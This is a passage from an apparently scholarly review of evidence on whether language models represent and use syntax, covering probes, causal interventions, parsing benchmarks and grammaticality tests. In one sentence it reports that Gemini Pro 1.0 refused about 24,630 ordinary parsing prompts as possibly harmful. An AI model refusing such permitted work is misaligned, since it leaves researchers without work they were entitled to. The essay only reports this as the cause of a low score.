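One reply to the objection is therefore to keep probes simple. The structural probe is simple, since *B* only forms weighted sums, but even a linear probe memorised much of the random tagging. Hewitt and Manning offer a stronger reply with their baselines. They trained the same probe on the same trees with states from a random network, and it recovered far fewer links. If the probe could learn to parse by itself, it should have done well there too.

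Unlike the random network's states, a trained model's states also contain a lot of information about meaning, which is a good guide to syntax. Anyone who knows that mice move and documents don't sign things can guess many links between words without any grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tried to remove this help by using nonsense sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They replaced words in an English treebank's test sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical type, adding the usual English endings. "The mouse by the cat moves" might become "The floop by the snade gribs". The correct tree stays the same because the word order, the endings and words like "by" remain.

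Diego-Simón and colleagues cite this work as evidence that probes do not generalise to such sentences and may depend on shallow cues. They also find that predictability hardly matters, and infer that probes should cope well with nonsense. These claims seem to conflict, but nonsense words are unfamiliar to the model as well as unexpected. "The ideas sleep" is surprising, yet "ideas" and "sleep" both appear many times in a model's training text, so the model has learned how each is used. It has to infer everything about "snade" from the surrounding words, and the program that splits text into tokens may break it into odd pieces. A probe may therefore fail on nonsense words because it relied on meaning or because the language model represents those words poorly.

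Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, answered the objection differently, by testing a probe on a distinction it could not have learned in training. "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have identical dependency trees, but in generative syntax, the tradition Chomsky founded, their unpronounced structure differs. "Wanted" is followed by a full clause with its own silent subject, while "seemed" is followed by a smaller unit in which "they" began as the subject before moving to the front. The path from "they" to "annoy" is therefore longer with "wanted".

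Kennedy trained structural probes for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 on ordinary dependency trees, in which the two sentences have the same distances, and then applied the probes to 33,120 sentences with six verbs of each kind. If the models' states reflected only what a dependency tree contains, the predicted distances would have been the same for both kinds of verb. But the distances from "they" to "annoy" and from "they" to "him" were longer with verbs like "want", as the theory predicts. The distances to "to" did not follow the prediction.

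The probe can't have learned this difference from its training trees, so the language models' states must contain it. It is less certain that the difference is syntactic. "Want" also differs from "seem" in meaning, because it attributes a desire to its subject, and with only six verbs of each kind, such differences might affect the distances too. The exception for "to" is also hard to explain, because a purely structural difference should lengthen the path to every word in the clause.

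### Encoding is not use

Even a perfect probe may find syntax in a model's states that later layers never use. A mechanic can tell how fast an engine is turning from its sound, but the sound does not drive the engine. A model might also use structure in a form that a probe can't read.

If models use the syntactic structure that probes find, the models from which probes recover it most accurately should be the best at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 openly available models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers, who included Manning, a co-inventor of the structural probe, trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and compared the probes' accuracy with each model's score on the minimal pairs.

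The structural probe's accuracy had no reliable relationship with BLiMP scores. It explained about 5% of the variation in them, which could easily be chance (p = 0.117). Of 13 areas of grammar, only agreement between words like "himself" and their antecedents showed a significant correlation. Even that may be an accident, because a control probe that predicted similarities between word vectors, not syntax, correlated with how well models handled irregular verb forms.

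Agarwal and colleagues then looked at individual sentences. A model presumably needs the link between a verb and its subject to choose the right verb, so they checked whether the probe found that link in the sentences where the model passed. They tested two difficult sets of agreement pairs and two difficult sets of sentences with displaced objects. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. If a probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model passed 70% of the pairs, the results would match 54% of the time even if they were unrelated (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

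This is a serious problem for anyone who treats probe accuracy as a measure of grammatical skill, but it is weaker evidence that models don't use syntax. Most of the models did well on BLiMP overall, which leaves little variation to explain, and Diego-Simón and colleagues' results suggest that the probes often fail on the long links that the difficult pairs require. Agarwal and colleagues also did not alter any states, which would directly test whether a model uses them.

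### Changing one direction in the model's state

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. In "I know that the man liked", the verb still needs an object, such as "him". Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether changing a model's internal state, while keeping the words the same, can make it treat the second sentence like the first.

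They ran both sentences through a model from the Pythia family, whose developers publish its weights and training data. At one word and one layer, they took the state *s* from the sentence with "who" and the state *b* from the sentence with "that". They then changed *b* along a single direction *a*:

new state = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here s·a and b·a measure how far each state extends in direction *a*. The formula replaces *b*'s value in that direction with the other sentence's value and leaves the rest of *b* unchanged. If the direction represents the presence of a filler that still needs a gap, the model should now predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked".

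To find *a*, the researchers trained it on 200 sentences and their partners, with the language model itself frozen. They then tested it on constructions that it had not been trained on. These are four of the seven:

| Construction | Without a gap | With a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know that the man liked … **him** | I know who the man liked … **.** |
| Cleft | It was clear that the man liked … **the boy** | It was the boy that the man liked … **.** |
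| Pseudo-cleft | That the man liked … **it** | Who the man liked … **was** |
| Relative clause | The boy and the man liked … **him** | The boy who the man liked … **was** |

The measure of success is how far the change shifts the odds between the two continuations. In an invented example, "him" starts with a probability of 0.20 and the full stop with 0.02, so "him" is ten times as likely. After the change, their probabilities are 0.05 and 0.25, so the full stop is five times as likely. The odds have shifted by a factor of 50, and the score is the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9.

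The prediction held. A direction trained on some of the constructions shifted the output in the others, and in single-clause sentences it did so from every position the researchers tested, starting with the filler. The direction had much less effect in two controls. One used pairs like "ran" and "liked", where the full stop and "him" are again the likely continuations but there is no filler, so the direction does not merely make full stops likely. The other used subject-verb agreement over a similar distance, so the direction does not merely carry forward information of any kind.

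This is hard to reconcile with a model that only stores word sequences. "I know who" and "It was the boy that" share no words, and gaps lead to different next words in different constructions. But the transfer was not what a single abstract rule would produce either:

- It was stronger when the fillers in both sets of sentences were alike in being people or things ("who" or "what"), although grammarians do not think that this changes the structure.
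- Common constructions tended to pass their effect on to others, and rare ones to receive it. Relative clauses, the most common of all, were an exception and passed on little.
- A direction trained on one-clause sentences had little effect in the middle of two-clause sentences and recovered only towards the second verb, where the gap could appear.

Boguraev and colleagues note that people may have similar irregularities, so these results do not show that the model's grammar is less rule-like than a human's.

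### Does the intervention invent what it finds?

The objection to probes applies here too, because the direction *a* comes from training. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) repeated the experiment on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and tested the trained directions on sentences with entirely new vocabulary and new templates. The directions did not generalise well, which suggests that they were partly fitted to the training sentences.

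Kumon and Yanaka therefore used activation patching, which involves no training. They took one component's output while the model read one sentence and inserted it while the model read the other. The results were consistent across old and new vocabulary, and across seven constructions with gaps. Three attention heads in the middle layers passed much of the information about the filler to the verb. The same trend appeared in a small set of natural sentences. The pattern was different for "Paris is the capital of", which has no gap but requires the model to connect two words over a similar distance.

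They then strengthened the output of the three heads and tested the model on BLiMP, which required it to compare whole sentences, not just predict one word. On sentences with gaps, accuracy rose or, where it was already near the maximum, stayed the same. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also rose, but only when another noun came between the subject and the verb. Most other areas of grammar showed no noticeable gain. The heads therefore seem to help the model connect words across intervening material whenever the structure requires it, which is close to what a dependency link describes.

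This is the best causal evidence, because the researchers found the heads in one set of sentences and then improved the model's grammar in another. It contradicts the pattern view's prediction about internal states, at least for these constructions. It also fits the partial view better than the strong structural view, because the researchers found no common mechanism for "any" and "ever" when they used the same method. These words need a suitable context, such as a question or the "No student" in "No student has ever liked", and the model used different components for different contexts.

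Frequency affected how quickly the model learned the shared mechanism. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a treebank of web text. Kumon and Yanaka examined copies of the model saved during its 143,000 training steps. The effect of patching the states had nearly reached its final strength by step 4,000 for embedded questions, but was still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. The finished model used the same heads for both constructions.

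### The same direction in other languages

Experiments in English can never fully rule out an explanation based on familiar words. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) left less room for that explanation by training a direction in one language and testing it in another. They used 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The test sentences covered object questions, the gender of pronouns ("James lied because he", "Mary lied because she") and subject-verb agreement.

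For agreement, the researchers trained a direction on pairs like "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". If the model handles number the same way in both languages, changing the English direction while the model reads the Italian for "The man near the table" should make it favour "sono" ("are") over "è" ("is"). On average, directions transferred between languages much better than to the controls. One control used the same sentences but paired them with arbitrary next words, "dog" after a singular subject and "run" after a plural one.

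Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. If the directions only matched words with their translations, grammatical similarity would not affect transfer. Transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, where the model can't rely on shared tokens. Boguraev and colleagues also found that most of the directions worked with grammatical sentence endings that were not in the training pairs.

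They used the same training method that Kumon and Yanaka criticise, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But fitting the English training sentences too closely would make transfer to Bulgarian less likely. The experiment shows that a model has a common representation of number, but not how it works number out. Arabic, for example, has a special form for exactly two. A direction trained on English singulars and plurals might fail there without revealing what the model does instead.

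## Asking models to find phrases and draw trees

Interventions on internal states show that a model can use structure while it predicts text. But a learner who asks a chatbot to underline the verb phrase wants it to identify that structure in grammatical terms. Researchers usually test this ability by giving a model sentences from a treebank and comparing its answers with the annotators'. Scores range from near zero to almost as high as a specialised parser's. Newer models do better, but scores also depend a lot on how researchers ask the question and mark the answer.

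### Nouns, phrases and clauses

Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models*, reported some of the lowest scores. They drew two samples of 1,000 Wall Street Journal sentences each from the part of the Penn Treebank used in the CoNLL-2000 competition. One was random. For the other, they sorted the sentences into eight groups by linguistic complexity and took 125 from each, because most sentences in the treebank are easy or moderately complex.

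Each question asked a model to find one kind of structure in one sentence, without any worked examples. There were 21 kinds, from nouns and punctuation marks up to T-units (a T-unit is a main clause together with its subordinate clauses). For each sentence, Cheng and Amiri calculated precision (the share of a model's answers that are right), recall (the share of the right answers that it finds) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. They then averaged over the sentences. GPT-3.5 had these F1 scores, out of 100:

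| Structure | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 66.1 | 62.9 |
| Verbs | 55.9 | 47.7 |
| Adjectives | 29.1 | 23.1 |
| Average of 11 word classes | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Noun phrases | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| Verb phrases | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Average of 6 phrase types | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Clauses | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average of 4 clause-level types | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama3-70b did best overall, with an F1 of 29.2 on the random sample and 26.1 on the balanced one, against 21.2 and 19.5 for GPT-3.5. The kind of structure mattered far more than the complexity of the sentence. In 6,892 of 21,000 questions (32.8%, although the paper gives 33.9%), GPT-3.5 reported structures that were not there.

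All of these models are old. The GPT-3.5 version dates from June 2023, and even Llama 3 came out in spring 2024, before the first models that reason at length in writing.

Cheng and Amiri suspect that the models rely on surface patterns and cannot build larger units out of smaller ones. Some of the errors fit this. In "He remains chief executive officer", GPT-3.5 labelled "officer" an adverb, which is wrong under any scheme. It also labelled "executive" an adjective where the answer key has a noun, a much more forgivable error because dictionaries list the word as both. GPT-3.5 described the Penn Treebank and the competition's format well when the researchers asked about them, so it could state definitions that it failed to apply.

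Other low scores have little to do with grammar. Gemini Pro 1.0 averaged an F1 of about 1, largely because it refused 24,630 prompts as possibly harmful. The smaller Llama 2 and Mistral models sometimes repeated the sentence or said they did not understand the task.

The T-unit scores are odd in another way. In a sentence with only one main clause, the T-unit is the whole sentence, so a model could answer correctly by repeating the sentence. Several models often gave the whole sentence as an answer, yet every model scored close to zero on T-units. This seems more likely to come from a mismatch in form between the answers and the answer key than from ignorance of grammar.

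### Marking "has signed the documents"

The verb phrase score of 2.3 may also partly reflect the answer key. The CoNLL-2000 data divide a sentence into flat chunks that never overlap, and a verb phrase is only the verb group. In "The manager has signed the documents", the correct answer is "has signed".

Suppose a model returns "has signed the documents", which is the verb phrase in a nested tree. If only exact matches count, its one answer is wrong and it has missed the one right answer, so precision, recall and F1 are all zero. A model that returned "the documents" would get the same score, although its answer contains no verb.

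Other ways of marking the same answer give very different results. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall:

| Key | What counts as right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "has signed" | The exact phrase | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| "has signed" | Each word that the answer shares with the key | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 67 |
| "has signed the documents" and "signed the documents" | The exact phrase | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 67 |

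The last row uses the Penn Treebank's nested verb phrases, from which the organisers of the competition derived their flat ones.

Cheng and Amiri name CoNLL-2000 as the source of their annotations, so the flat convention presumably applied. They do not say whether a partly correct answer earned any credit, or how they scored sentences that contain none of the structure being tested. If those sentences scored zero, a rare type like the conjunction phrase ("as well as") would have a very low average even if a model answered perfectly.

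Convention can't fully explain the low scores. "The manager" and "the documents" are noun phrases in both the flat scheme and the nested one, and short noun phrases like these are common, yet GPT-3.5 scored only 11.8 on noun phrases. The study is good evidence that the models of 2023 answered such questions unreliably, but only weak evidence that they had no analysis to draw on. Cheng and Amiri accept that prompting cannot fully replace examining a model's probabilities.

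Results on whole trees also count against the stronger conclusion. *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (2023) reports an F1 of 76.87 for phrase-structure trees that a language model produced without training on annotated examples. The model received comments on its tree and tried again. The trees were often invalid or changed the words of the sentence, but a system with almost no ability to find phrases could not reach that score.

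### Whole sentences

Researchers score dependency parses of whole sentences with two percentages. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words with the right head, and the labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share with both the right head and the right relation label. Suppose a model parses "The documents were signed by the manager" correctly except that it labels "manager" *obl* instead of *obl:agent*. All seven heads are right, so the UAS is 100%, but only six words also have the right label, so the LAS is 86%.

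Reported scores for English vary widely. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o scored 12.4 UAS and 7.9 LAS when given no examples, while the Stanford parser, a program that learns from treebanks, scored 91.3 and 88.6. GPT-4o still gave 89.6% of the words the right part of speech. A parse identifies each head by its position in the sentence, so a model that miscounts by one can get nearly every head wrong even if it understands the sentence. The paper found that the parses were incoherent and often not trees, and concluded that models understand structure but cannot write it out exactly.

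The same paper offers a little evidence for the first half of that conclusion. GPT-4 judged proposed parses of 20 sentences in which a prepositional phrase could attach to more than one word. It did no better than chance when asked for a general critique, but got 19 of the 20 right (95%) when the prompt pointed to that phrase.

Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, ran a much larger test. They used all 2,077 test sentences of an English web treebank and two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The prompt gave the sentence already divided into numbered words, along with the list of Universal Dependencies relations and the required output format. In some conditions, it also included sentences with their correct parses:

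| What the prompt added | gpt-oss UAS | gpt-oss LAS | Qwen UAS | Qwen LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1 | 64.7 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| The same three examples every time | 76.5 | 67.3 | 76.3 | 65.3 |
| Three examples with a similar meaning | 79.6 | 70.5 | 80.8 | 70.5 |
| Three examples with similar parts of speech | 80.4 | 72.4 | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| One worked example and room to reason in writing | 78.6 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 61.7 |

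Stanza, a parser trained on 12,544 sentences from the same treebank, scored 90.7 on UAS and 88.0 on LAS. With well-chosen examples, the language models were still about 15 points behind on LAS, but they were far above GPT-4o's 7.9, and nearly all of their answers were in a usable format. Afridi and colleagues switched off gpt-oss's built-in reasoning, so its scores may understate what it can do.

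Two other studies from 2026 tested stronger models on other languages. Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026), in *AfriSUD*, built treebanks for nine African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, and sampled examples for the prompt at random. Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026), in *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, searched an Arabic treebank for the ten sentences most similar in spelling to each test sentence. In this table, each pair of figures is UAS and LAS:

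| Test | Model | No examples | With examples | Trained parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine African languages, five examples | GPT-5.2 | 40.4 and 16.5 | 66.5 and 52.5 | 84.4 and 77.5 |
| Nine African languages, five examples | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 and 42.4 | 73.0 and 59.2 | 84.4 and 77.5 |
| Arabic, ten examples | GPT-5.2 | 84.1 and 72.8 | 88.6 and 85.0 | 91.7 and 89.3 |
| Arabic, ten examples | Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 and 78.3 | 90.7 and 88.2 | 91.7 and 89.3 |

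In Arabic, Gemini 3 Flash came within about a point of the best specialised parser. These appear to be the most recent general-purpose models with published scores of this kind. No such scores seem to exist yet for models released in the second half of 2026.

### What a few examples can teach

Five parsed sentences raised GPT-5.2's average LAS from 16.5 to 52.5, and a single random example raised it to 39.9. Five sentences are too few to teach the grammar of a language like Swahili, so most of the improvement probably came from showing the model the annotation scheme.

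The African treebanks make this explanation especially plausible because they don't use Universal Dependencies. They use a related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, in which auxiliaries and prepositions are heads. The two schemes contain much the same information, and a program can convert one into the other by fixed rules. But they disagree about the heads in a simple English sentence:

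| Word | Head in Universal Dependencies | Head in the surface-syntactic scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The | manager | manager |
| manager | signed | has |
| has | signed | none (root) |
| signed | none (root) | has |
| the | documents | documents |
| documents | signed | signed |

If a model produced a perfect Universal Dependencies parse and the researcher marked it with the other scheme's key, only three of the six heads would be right, a UAS of 50%. The two schemes also name the subject and object relations differently, so only the two determiners would have both the right head and the right label, an LAS of 33%. A model given no examples may well use Universal Dependencies, because text about it is probably much more common in training data.

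For one possessive relation specific to the African treebanks, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right head 65% of the time but never the right label, using broader labels such as the one for objects. For the relation that links a verb to its auxiliary, it chose the right head only 39% of the time, which Buzaaba and colleagues take as a sign of real difficulty with structure. In Naija, an English-based creole of Nigeria, it flattened chains of auxiliaries that should have been attached to one another. In Yoruba, it made the main verb the root where the answer key has a focus marker. But Universal Dependencies also attaches auxiliaries flatly and prefers the main verb as root, so some of these errors may again come from following the wrong convention.

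The same effect was smaller in English. The gap between UAS and LAS for gpt-oss fell from 10.4 points without examples to 8.0 with the best examples, compared with 2.7 for Stanza. The share of correctly attached words that also had the right label rose from 86% to 90%. gpt-oss never correctly assigned the label for nouns that modify another noun without a preposition until the researchers picked examples to suit each sentence. That label appears only 111 times in the test set, but it is hard to guess how a treebank uses such a label without seeing it. Afridi and colleagues also saw large gains on possessives and on sentences like "The manager is tired", where Universal Dependencies makes "tired" the head rather than "is".

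People who annotate treebanks have the same trouble with labels. Before they settled their differences, two trained native speakers of Kinyarwanda chose the same head for 82.2% of words, and the same head and label for 76.0%. For Yoruba, the figures were 89.6% and 79.8%. We can hardly expect a model to match a treebank much more often than its annotators agreed with each other.

A specialised parser can also lose points because of a convention. In the Arabic treebank, 545 of the 1,918 test inputs have more than one root, but an earlier version of the best parser allowed only one. When the developers removed this limit without changing the trained network, the parser's LAS rose from 87.5 to 89.3, which moved it from just below Gemini 3 Flash to just above it.

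The Arabic study also contains the best evidence against putting everything down to convention. Adel and colleagues tried several ways of choosing examples with Qwen3, an openly available model whose LAS without examples was 28.9:

| Examples in the prompt | LAS with one example | LAS with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar in spelling | 29.7 | 34.2 |
| Random | 46.3 | 62.2 |
| Most similar in spelling | 61.5 | 74.0 |

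If examples only conveyed the general scheme, almost any ten sentences should help a great deal, but the least similar ones barely helped. This doesn't refute the convention account, because an example can only show how annotators treat the constructions it contains, and the least similar sentences may contain few of the relevant ones. But if an example shares a phrase with the test sentence, the model can also copy the analysis of that phrase instead of working it out.

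Something similar could happen in English, where the best examples resembled the sentence to be parsed in length and parts of speech, so a model might copy an example's tree. Afridi and colleagues warn that sentences with similar parts of speech can have different structures, as "signed by the manager" and "signed by the deadline" do, and that their results don't show whether structure, labels or shared words caused the gains. Random examples are harder to copy from, so the jump in the African languages is better evidence that models know more than their scores without examples suggest.

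Some discrepancies are clearly errors. When Gemini 3 Flash had to divide raw Arabic text into words before parsing it, 56% of its discrepancies in a sample of 500 sentences were words that did not occur in the text, including the English word "village". Even with the best examples, gpt-oss gave about one English word in five the wrong head. Stanza had learned the same conventions from thousands of sentences, so its ten-point lead over gpt-oss reflects both better knowledge of the conventions and better parsing, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

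### Spelling out the convention

Another way to reduce the problem is to ask a narrower question and state the rules in full. Morgan and Flinker (2025) did this in *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models*, because psychologists need to know how often each verb occurs with an object, a clause and so on. "Believe", for example, can take an object ("believe the story") or a clause ("believe the story is true").

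Their prompt told GPT-4o to act as an expert linguist, find the clause containing a given verb, and return only the phrases that the verb requires, leaving out optional expressions of time, manner and place. It also told GPT-4o not to supply anything missing, so "I ate" would count as having no object. The prompt included examples and asked for Penn Treebank labels. A linguist then analysed 300 sentences by hand, 100 each for "realize", "believe" and "loan". GPT-4o's analysis matched the linguist's on 79% of them, the Berkeley Neural Parser's on 69% and the Stanford parser's on 59%.

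Morgan and Flinker also compared the resulting statistics with counts that four linguists had made by hand for an earlier study. For the share of each verb's uses that have an object, GPT-4o's figures accounted for about 42% of the variation between verbs in the linguists' counts, and the Berkeley parser's accounted for 19%. GPT-4o also did better on the other six patterns.

This same model, GPT-4o, had an LAS of 7.9 when parsing whole English sentences. Part of its advantage here comes from the task. Penn Treebank trees do not cleanly separate the phrases a verb requires from optional ones, so parsers trained on them have not learned the distinction the linguist was making. GPT-4o was given instructions about that distinction.

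GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4o, wrote the sentences, and Morgan and Flinker accept that GPT-4o may find such sentences easier to analyse. Morgan and Flinker left out passives because the parsers treated them inconsistently and linguists disagree about how to classify them. Only 75 of the 61,502 sentences were passive, or about one in 800, whereas Leong and Linzen put the share of passives in ordinary utterances at roughly one in ten. The study therefore supports the claim that a model can apply a clearly stated analysis to simple active sentences, but it offers no evidence about passives and very little about the prose that people write.

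### Trees for linguists to grade

A human grader can accept any defensible analysis, which avoids much of the trouble with answer keys. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) used human graders in *Large linguistic models*, which they later extended to newer models. In all, they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a preview version of OpenAI's o1. For each of three syntax tasks, they wrote 30 sentences that were not available online. They asked the models for trees in the style of X-bar theory, a standard textbook framework, written as code for a drawing program. Three graduate students in linguistics marked each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

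| Task | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a tree for each meaning of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a tree for a sentence with phrases nested inside phrases of the same type | 87% | about 36% |
| Draw a tree that marks where a displaced phrase came from | 93% | 20 to 27% |

One of the ambiguous sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted her plaster cast out or that she wanted another woman thrown out. O1 drew a different tree for each meaning, with "her cast" as a noun phrase in one and "cast out" as a verb phrase in the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the sentence as ambiguous but labelled "her cast" a noun phrase both times.

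A harder example has one clause inside another: "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." O1 drew the nested clauses correctly. When asked to add another layer, it produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented", which few people could come up with on the spot. The new sentence is grammatical, although the prose is now written by a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired. Sentences like this hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so a model has few to imitate.

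The examples of displaced phrases included passives, where the tree has to mark the empty place after the participle, as the Penn Treebank does with an asterisk. o1 scored 93% on 30 sentences, so it failed on only two.

These results contradict one prediction of the pattern view, that a model will analyse textbook sentences correctly and fail on new ones. O1 can't have copied trees for sentences that nobody had published. But it could have adapted trees for similar sentences, because the constructions are common in textbooks. The sample was also small, with 30 sentences per task.

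The marking was lenient in places. The students checked only the skill being tested, so they could mark a tree correct for showing the ambiguity even if it had other errors. For example, o1's tree for the sentence about Eliza's cast labelled "out" an adjective. The models' near-perfect scores for saying whether a sentence was ambiguous or had nested structure also mean little. Every sentence in the ambiguity task was ambiguous and every sentence in the nesting task had nested structure, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

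Murphy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a later model, o3-mini-high, and explicitly dispute the claim that models have metalinguistic ability. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Test of o1 | Test of o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Preview of a large reasoning model | Small reasoning model, set to high effort |
| Material | 30 new sentences for each syntax task | 26 prompts on many topics, from palindromes to paradoxes |
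| Comparison | Three other models | None |
| Marking | Three students, majority vote | The researchers themselves |
| Tree drawing | 90 sentences | A handful of prompts |
| Result | Mostly correct trees | Faulty trees and explanations |

The only existing sentence they asked o3-mini-high to draw a tree for was "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". It is ungrammatical because it has three nouns that each need a verb but only two verbs. O3-mini-high called it acceptable and added a second "met" to the tree. This is a failure, since a parser should not add words, but people often overlook a missing verb in such sentences too. O1 drew the structure of a complete sentence, which is a different skill from noticing that a sentence is incomplete, so the two results don't conflict.

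Several of the other prompts asked the model to invent ungrammatical sentences. Once it offered "Who did who see?", which Murphy and colleagues count as a failure because they consider the question grammatical. But linguists have long used questions like this, in which the object's question word comes before the subject's, as standard examples of ungrammatical sentences. The model was probably repeating the literature, which would fit the view that models reproduce patterns, but it is hard to call the answer wrong.

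In another test, o3-mini-high judged 16 sentences. It correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones, but also rejected three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical. One was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a painting or a pet. Another was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which many speakers accept although the classic textbook rule for reflexives excludes it. These errors show that the model applies rules rigidly and doesn't look for unusual readings. davinci3 made very different errors, accepting nearly everything.

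Some of the failures are harder to excuse. When Murphy and colleagues asked for an unquestionably ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote one that was grammatical but strange in meaning. It also failed to make an error in one sentence depend on the syntax of the previous one. A linguist could do both tasks. But the researchers collected no human scores, and they acknowledge that the bad trees may reflect trouble with drawing rather than syntax.

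Beguš and colleagues have the better evidence on whether a model can draw a correct tree for a new, well-formed sentence, because they used more sentences, independent graders and the same questions for every model. The o3-mini-high study gives a better idea of what happens when the request is unusual or the sentence is ungrammatical. Learners' sentences are often ungrammatical, and a model that silently corrects a sentence before analysing it will describe something the learner did not write.

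Even newer models have trouble writing a grammar, which requires rules that fit many sentences at once, whereas a tree has to fit only one. *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b to write formal grammars for Cantonese and English that a computer can run, after seeing one example. GPT-5.4 did better, and both models generally did better when the prompt contained the analyses the grammar should produce as well as the sentences. But both struggled to make the phrase-structure rules, dictionary entries and other constraints work together, especially when one grammar had to cover several constructions.

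## When familiar wording and structure point to different answers

Most English sentences can't show whether a model follows structure or familiar wording, because both lead to the same result. "The manager will resign" has only one auxiliary, so moving the first auxiliary and moving the main clause's auxiliary both give "Will the manager resign?" A model with the wrong rule could therefore write such questions perfectly. Sentences are informative when wording and structure give different answers. In those cases, the pattern view predicts that a model will follow the wording, the strong structural view predicts that it will follow the structure, and the partial view predicts that it will follow the structure only in common constructions.

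### Which auxiliary moves to the front

"The manager who has signed the contract will resign" has two auxiliaries, and the first one belongs to a relative clause inside the subject.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | Read from the left until an auxiliary appears ("has") and move it | Has the manager who signed the contract will resign? |
| Move the main clause's auxiliary | Find the whole subject ("the manager who has signed the contract") and move the auxiliary after it ("will") | Will the manager who has signed the contract resign? |

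English speakers accept only the question that begins with "Will". Nearby words are a poor guide to which question is correct. The wrong question contains short stretches that are grammatical by themselves, such as "who signed the contract" and "the contract will resign", while the right one contains "the contract resign", which looks like an agreement error.

Noam Chomsky made such questions famous by arguing that children learn the structural rule despite hearing too few such questions to learn it from examples. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) searched 100 million words of the kind of language children hear and read. Even with a deliberately broad search, they found that questions with a relative clause in the subject made up only about 0.22% of the sentences.

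Researchers can put a neural network in the same position. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) describe the usual design. The network learns from 100,000 examples, in which it either copies a statement or turns it into a question. Some of the statements it copies have a relative clause after the subject, but those it turns into questions never do, so both rules fit the training questions equally well. Researchers then test the network on 10,000 questions that only the structural rule forms correctly.

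Ordinary networks have mostly failed this test. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) found that transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, followed word order rather than structure. But transformers can come to use the structural rule if training continues long after they get the training examples right, and Ahuja and colleagues, in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), linked the use of this rule to training on word prediction. DuSell and Cotterell gave their networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, which suits keeping track of unfinished phrases. At best, a network got 32% of the questions entirely right, while earlier networks typically got none. A transformer can evidently learn either rule, so we have to test the large models to find out which one they use.

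Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model rate sentences from 1 to 5. The 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences covered three constructions. Johnsen expected a 5 for each grammatical sentence and a 1 for each ungrammatical one, and did not collect ratings from people. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones for all the English questions with relative clauses. For the Norwegian questions with relative clauses, the paper reports a 78% match in one place and 100% in another. Llama did about as well in English and slightly worse in Norwegian.

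The wrong questions may have been too easy to reject, though. Johnsen's example is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?", but the corresponding statement, "The boy who is crying will go outside", has no "had" to move. Moving the first auxiliary would give "Is the boy who crying will go outside?", and a model could detect even that error from "who crying" without finding the subject.

GPT-4 performed unevenly on the other two constructions. It scored close to 100% on English sentences like "Which report did the clerk file without reading?", which the partial view predicted would be difficult. It did worse on sentences like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", matching 83% of the expected ratings in English and only 29% in Norwegian. In both constructions, one question phrase is the object of two verbs, so a model with a fully general rule should not do so much worse on one than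 on the other.

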